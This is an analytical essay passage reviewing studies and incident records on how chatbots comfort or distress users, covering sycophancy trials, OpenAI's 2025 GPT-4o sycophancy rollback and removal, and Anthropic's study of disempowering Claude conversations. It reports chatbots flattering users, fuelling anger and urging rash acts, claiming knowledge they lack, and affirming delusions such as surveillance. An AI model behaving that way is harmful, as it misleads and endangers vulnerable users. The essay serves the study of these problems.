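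In a shorter experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one chat with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (an effect of 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26). The second result is relevant to Dewey's account, in which people keep inquiring only while something still feels unsettled.

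Offering a choice of chatbots would probably not help. When 500 people tried all three kinds without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Advice that people follow

Advice can also please people without helping them, even when the AI isn't unusually flattering. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rest talked to it about their hobbies.

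Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. They were hardly more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60 percent followed advice even when acting on it would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse.

On a five-point scale of how much the advice made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who had not. The hobby group showed the same one-point difference between people who had followed suggestions and people who had not. A company that surveyed only the advice group would miss this and think its product was working. On a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires, the advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group straight after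 the conversation (a difference of 0.09) and about the same at follow-up (0.02).

The early dip doesn't count against the advice, because talking about an unhappy marriage brings it to mind, which is a necessary first step in examining it. The lack of any later gain counts more against it, although three weeks is a short time to change careers. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers also screened out harmful replies before participants saw them, which consumer products may not do as carefully.

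When the chatbot had people's personal details, slightly more of them followed its advice (77.7 percent instead of 73.6), and their well-being at follow-up was a little higher, though still no higher than in the hobby group. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot each day for five days. The chatbot had a summary of their answers to a long survey, a memory of their earlier conversations, or neither. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on the information it had about them.

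Before that trial, the researchers ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. This was only an observation, but the researchers had not set out to upset anyone.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot acts like a friend. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made its replies warmer and more personal, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

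In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Developers mostly train models on first impressions, which here would have led them to overestimate how much people wanted warmth.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported every week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and the warm versions raised this sadness by 6 points on average. The sadness grew over the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by it. About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person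 fell into this group.

The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit faded. After four weeks, they had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations), and any effect on loneliness and social connection was too small to distinguish from chance (0.04). People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about politics.

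The sadness at parting resembles the alarm on ward B, where the assistant upset the nurses and then soothed them. The chatbot creates the sadness, and another conversation relieves it. A user might take the feeling as evidence that her life is empty without the chatbot, although she didn't feel that way before she used it. We are also sad when human friends leave, and we don't regard that sadness as manufactured, but friends usually give us something in return. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit from the chatbot, although a few minutes a day for a month may have been too little to produce one.

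### Relief that mends and relief that hides

Other researchers have found that AI support relieves distress. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. People seemed to benefit from feeling heard. In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer eased loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. Students who used a wellness app for six weeks reported better well-being than students who did not.

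A chatbot designed for treatment has produced larger effects. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested one, Therabot, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among depressed people who used it, and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. A comparison with chat about hobbies would have been stricter, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing.

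For a depressed person, the misery is a large part of what is wrong, so relieving it does much to treat the condition. Nobody can undo the loss that causes grief, so soothing a grieving person doesn't hide a problem that anyone could fix. The difficult cases are those where the distress is about something that could change.

Suppose a man has moved to a city where he knows nobody, and talking to a companion chatbot every evening makes him feel less lonely. If the conversations give him the confidence to join a choir, the relief has helped reduce his isolation, but if they make it bearable to stay at home, the relief has hidden it. He might get the same score on a loneliness questionnaire in both cases.

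To find out whether a chatbot merely hides loneliness, researchers could measure something besides the feeling, such as how many people the man in the new city sees. Doctors did this with asthma patients when they tested how much air they could blow out. Taking the chatbot away to see whether the loneliness comes back is less useful, because diabetics also fall ill again when they stop taking insulin, and nobody thinks that insulin merely hides diabetes.

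Another question is whether the comfort depends on something false. Anderson and colleagues distinguish sympathising with a person's feelings from endorsing her beliefs. A chatbot can acknowledge that a quarrel was painful without saying who was right, which leaves the user a reason to think about the quarrel. This kind of comfort may even help repair the relationship, since people can find it easier to apologise once they have calmed down.

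Few trials have measured both how people feel and their actual condition. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

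By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people (a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each). One would expect this if the chatbot were hiding loneliness. However, everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Since they chose how long to talk, the loneliness may have come first. The researchers did assign the topics, and people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less dependent (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5) than people who could talk about anything. People who used the chatbot's voices seemed less lonely than people who typed, but that comparison is hard to interpret because it adjusts for time spent, which the voices increased.

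In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than 30 assistants in the users' browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. The two-week group spent about as much time working as before, and their emotional state did not measurably change.

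These people had mostly used AI for practical tasks and rarely for company, and nothing suggests that the chatbots had been soothing them. The chatbots had been answering questions that users might otherwise have asked a colleague or a sister, and users had lost some contact with people without deciding to give it up. In written comments, 7.7 percent of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. If this explanation is right, users had slightly less social contact and little reason to connect any loneliness with AI.

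The effect is small, and people knew they had given up AI, so they may have expected to become more sociable. But a difference in loneliness of 0.16 remained two weeks after the trial among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Heavy daily users benefited no more than light ones. This gives some reason to doubt that heavy use caused the loneliness Fang and colleagues observed, although their participants used chatbots differently.

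### Feeds that make people angry

Companies whose income depends on attention have a reason to cause distress if distress holds attention. Social media platforms are often suspected of this because they commonly rank posts by how likely people are to click, reply or share.

An early experiment found very small effects. In 2014 Adam Kramer and colleagues reported that Facebook had altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, by about a tenth of a percentage point. The largest effect size was 0.02, a tenth of what psychologists call small. The public objected mainly because Facebook had not asked its users first.

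*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved those posts up or down in volunteers' feeds as they loaded. Seeing more of these posts immediately made people angrier and sadder. In the version published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw more of them felt about 2 points colder toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer.

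Whoever controls a feed can therefore increase anger. To examine whether platforms do so, Milli and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for about 800 users and the posts those users would have seen in chronological order, then asked the users about both. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38 percent. Across the first ten posts of every feed, the algorithm showed Elon Musk 1,236 more times than the chronological order did and Reuters 518 fewer times.

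Users said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer them to the chronological ones. The platform ranked posts by clicks, which did not match what users said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but the feeds may also have shown people more from their own side. Asking people what they want is better than counting their clicks, but some people may not want to hear from opponents.

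Together, the experiment and the audit are fair evidence that engagement ranking produces some anger for profit. But the audit compared feeds without following anyone over time, and neither team established how much of the anger was deserved. A hostile post about a corrupt minister may be accurate, and a reader's anger at it could then be a good signal. A platform that pushed all hostile posts down the feed would remove manufactured anger but also suppress real grievances. To separate the two, researchers would have to check whether the posts are accurate.

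### From individuals to a society

These trials compare people who live in the same society at the same time. This makes them convincing about individuals but limits what they can show about shared values. People who give up AI for two weeks still have friends who use it. If a whole country came to expect instant understanding from everyone, both groups in a trial would share that expectation, and the trial would show no difference between them.

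Researchers' values also affect which outcomes they choose to measure. Cheng and colleagues count greater willingness to apologize as a good result. Senior nurses on a ward that prizes endurance might count it as a good result if a chatbot left their colleagues with less to say to one another.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals can matter when hundreds of millions of people use the same systems. They may be right, but a trial of a few weeks can't show whether such effects add up or wear off. People tired of the warm chatbots within a month, but adaptive preferences may take years to form, and Fuerstein thought changes in moral belief could take generations.

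Some effects would also not show up in any one person's results. The women who met at Cornell in 1975 found a name for sexual harassment because each of them still felt the need to talk about what had happened to her. If each had instead described it to a sympathetic chatbot the evening before and felt that she had talked about it enough, a trial might have recorded that they all slept better, but the meeting might never have taken place.

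## Records of AI products that soothed or upset their users

Records of AI products in use cover far more people than the trials did, over longer periods, and no researcher screened out harmful replies. But people decide how much to use a product, and the companies that sell the products own most of the records.

### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will soothe a user who wants reassurance and make an angry user angrier.

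OpenAI had combined several changes meant to improve the model's use of memory, recent data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing the changes one at a time. The case resembles the hospital ward where consoling patients raised the score more easily than fixing what was wrong, but it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery.

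Before the release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. An A/B test is a kind of controlled trial, so it can be good evidence of what people like, but this one had no measure that would have revealed the flattery.

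The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before its release. They said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the testers explicitly raised it, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's required pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy either. Managers chose to rely on favorable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

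The testers' unease is a good example of felt breakdown, because they noticed that something was wrong before they could say what. Describing it as a problem of tone probably made it easier to overrule. If a tester had said that the model encouraged people who were about to do something rash, the same unease might have stopped the release.

However, the testers' unease depended partly on OpenAI's values. The company chose people who had absorbed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Their reaction was therefore evidence that the product had departed from the company's values, but it could not show whether those values were good.

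After releasing the update, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback contributed to both the release and the withdrawal. This was possible because a thumbs-up rates one exchange, while someone who writes in to complain can describe a pattern across many.

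OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to block a release over a model's personality even when A/B tests looked good. It had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like the delayed ratings on the ward, measuring long-term satisfaction would work only against comfort that wears off.

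### The removal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Thousands of people protested within hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did, according to a copy of his statement posted by Willison (2025).

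In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some people wrote that they could not stop crying. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said losing it without notice was a huge blow.

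Others objected mainly to having no choice. Lai argues that the lack of choice turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, but the analysis shows only that the two kinds of language tended to appear in the same posts. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a companion that had helped with some of the hardest moments of their life. The user also says OpenAI had promised in writing two months earlier that GPT-4o would stay. If that is true, some of the distress was about a broken promise, which would be a reasonable complaint about any product.

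The dispute continued after OpenAI brought the model back. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

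Some users disputed what that figure meant. One replied that usage had fallen only because GPT-4o was no longer the default and people had to pay for it, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It*. A small percentage can also be many people, since 0.1 percent of 100 million is 100,000. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the removal, a host told him thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune (2026).

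Developers could still build some versions of GPT-4o into their own software. But on February 17 OpenAI also withdrew the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, and Wu notes that OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of the later model. Many people who missed GPT-4o could therefore no longer get the version they had known.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could preserve it without the company's help. OpenAI planned to shut down the oldest fixed copy on October 23 and has since scheduled the last two for January 14, 2027.

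### A real loss or a product built to be liked

Users may have been upset because they lost something whose value OpenAI had failed to recognize. Wu's study of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 supports this reading. People wrote about what they had built up through long use, and many judged the replacements inadequate. Wu concludes that a technically newer model does not necessarily replace the old one for the people using it. OpenAI accepted part of this when it said some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped later models.

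The other reading is that OpenAI had built a system to be liked, and the grief showed only how well this had worked. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that once people are attached to a model, later safety changes become politically or commercially difficult. If so, a company might hesitate to withdraw a model it has found to be harmful because its users love it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this reading some support, since the warmer chatbots made people sadder to leave but brought no lasting benefit to their emotional health.

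Even on the second reading, the grief is not quite a manufactured signal, because OpenAI gained from people's attachment but not obviously from their grief, which embarrassed the company and delayed its plans. The origin of an attachment also doesn't settle whether losing it does harm. If a hotel trains its porters to be friendly so that guests come back, a lonely guest may still lose something when his favorite porter leaves.

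Some of the grief may have been about users' existing isolation rather than about GPT-4o or OpenAI. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, Altman found it "heartbreaking" that some users said nobody had ever supported them before. If the chatbot had made their isolation bearable, removing it exposed the problem. Their distress would then be evidence about how the people around them had treated them, and bringing the model back would hide that problem again.

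To help separate these readings, people who say the newer models are worse for their work could do the same tasks with an old and a new model, without knowing which was which. If their work was worse with the new one, they had lost something useful, however attached they were to the old one. Researchers could also check whether people became most attached after the model had helped them or after it had flattered them.

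Researchers could also follow people who lost GPT-4o. August 2025 would have allowed a rough comparison, because Plus subscribers soon got the model back and people on the free plan did not. If it had been giving real support, those who lost it for good should have slept worse, worked less well or withdrawn from friends. If it had mainly created a desire for itself, they should have missed it for a while and otherwise done as well as before. Since paying users differ from free users, researchers would have to compare how much each group changed.

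Finding that the grief faded would not show that what people had lost was worthless, since people also recover from the death of a friend they valued. The length of the campaign is weak evidence too, because those who got over the loss stopped posting about it, and the people still campaigning a year later are likely to be the most attached.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says that no published study had tested the claims people made about GPT-4o and its successors, and sets out to do so with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models. Such an assessment can check whether the newer models are colder, but finding out whether people were better off with the warmer one requires evidence about their lives from outside the conversations.

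### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has searched its records for conversations that might lead people to think or act in ways they would not endorse. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

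Anthropic illustrates the three forms with someone who asks whether his partner is manipulating him. Claude might agree without question that his partner is, and distort his beliefs. It might tell him to put self-protection ahead of communication, and replace his values with its own. Or it might write an angry message that he sends unchanged and later regrets.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Another Claude model rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating a mild case as moderate would count as a success.

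Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But Sharma and colleagues point out that at 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1 percent of those on software.

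Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often it agreed too readily with what people already believed, or claimed to know things it could not know, such as what somebody's boyfriend was thinking. People usually invited this by asking Claude to tell them whether they were in the wrong or to write a message for them, and they rarely objected to the answer.

To find out whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions.

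Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. For instance, people sent a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average where people's value judgments or actions appeared to have gone wrong in this way, but still above average where people had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them.

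These results don't show the same people changing their minds, because each conversation was rated only once. The low ratings are also partly due to the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly.

The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues lowered their ratings once they learned that their television lacked the feature they wanted. Someone whom Claude has falsely convinced that his relatives are spying on him may never learn the truth. He may lose money and friends over the belief and still rate the conversation highly, even if a company waited a year to ask him.

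Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and had the reward model choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set. The model didn't strongly favor disempowering replies, although users' thumbs-up ratings had suggested it might, and it didn't filter them out either.

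### Delusional spirals

Since 2025, journalists have described people who became absorbed in delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Anderson and colleagues summarize several of these accounts. In one, a person began with a speculative late-night chat and over several days became immersed in an elaborate story, eating and sleeping badly while the chatbot kept up a sense of progress and urgency. In others, people grew so fixated and paranoid that their families called emergency services, and some of the users ended up in a hospital or jail.

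In some of these accounts, the users were uneasy about what was happening. Anderson and colleagues describe people who told the chatbot they were frightened, stressed, or no longer sleeping. One asked it for a sanity check. The chatbots kept affirming the story instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation or urging the person to talk to somebody else. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude's records, where people asked "am I crazy?" and Claude assured them that they really were under surveillance.

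In Dewey's terms, these people had a felt breakdown and were trying to begin an inquiry. The chatbots left the feeling in place but described it falsely. If a man believes that he is the target of a conspiracy, his fear seems to confirm it, and he becomes surer as his distress grows. Most of the suppressed signals considered so far involve people who report too little trouble, but this man may report a great deal. Anyone who takes his report at face value will look for the trouble in the wrong place.

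Accounts like these are useful in the same way as medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a few patients who fell ill after taking a new drug. They can show that something happens and suggest what to look for. The transcripts are especially useful because they preserve the order of events, so a reader can see that the user expressed fear and the chatbot then carried on as before, without relying on anyone's memory.

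These records can't show that a chatbot caused a user's delusion. Someone who is already becoming psychotic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because he is ill, and might have become just as ill with a diary or an online forum. Even if the chatbot made him worse, the transcript doesn't show how a conversation with a more skeptical one would have gone.

They also can't show how common such cases are. Suppose that 100 million people use chatbots and that 1 in 10,000 of them would develop a delusion this year in any case. Many of those 10,000 people would discuss the delusion with a chatbot, so journalists could find many such transcripts even if chatbots had no effect. To find out whether chatbots add to the number, researchers would have to compare the rate of new delusions among users with the rate among similar non-users. The figures from Claude can't replace that comparison, because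 they count conversations, and one person may have dozens.

Trends in the records are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Newer versions of Claude may have contributed, but people may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or they may have complained less about simple errors as the models improved, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

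### People who never complain

These records don't include most users' opinions. Users who felt nothing when GPT-4o disappeared had no reason to post about it, and those who disliked its flattery may have just closed the app. Anthropic acknowledges that people who rate conversations may not be typical and tend to rate the ones that stand out as very good or very bad.

A user can stay silent because the chatbot served her well, because it served her badly but she couldn't be bothered to say so, or because it persuaded her she had nothing to complain about. The last possibility is the hardest to detect. Sharma and colleagues found no cases in the December sample in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably gone wrong, but they could have found one only if the user had recognized it and told Claude in the same conversation. They compare this kind of distortion to losing oneself in a relationship,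 which people may not notice for years.

Anthropic suggests interviewing users, studying them over many conversations and running randomized trials. The interviews would be most useful if the company chose people at random and included those who had never rated anything, much as Kitcher wanted societies to review their restrictions without waiting for someone to object. It would also help to interview the people around them, whose ratings no company collects. In some of the press accounts, relatives read the conversations and, because they did not share the delusion, could see that the user had taken ordinary words of support as proof that it was true.
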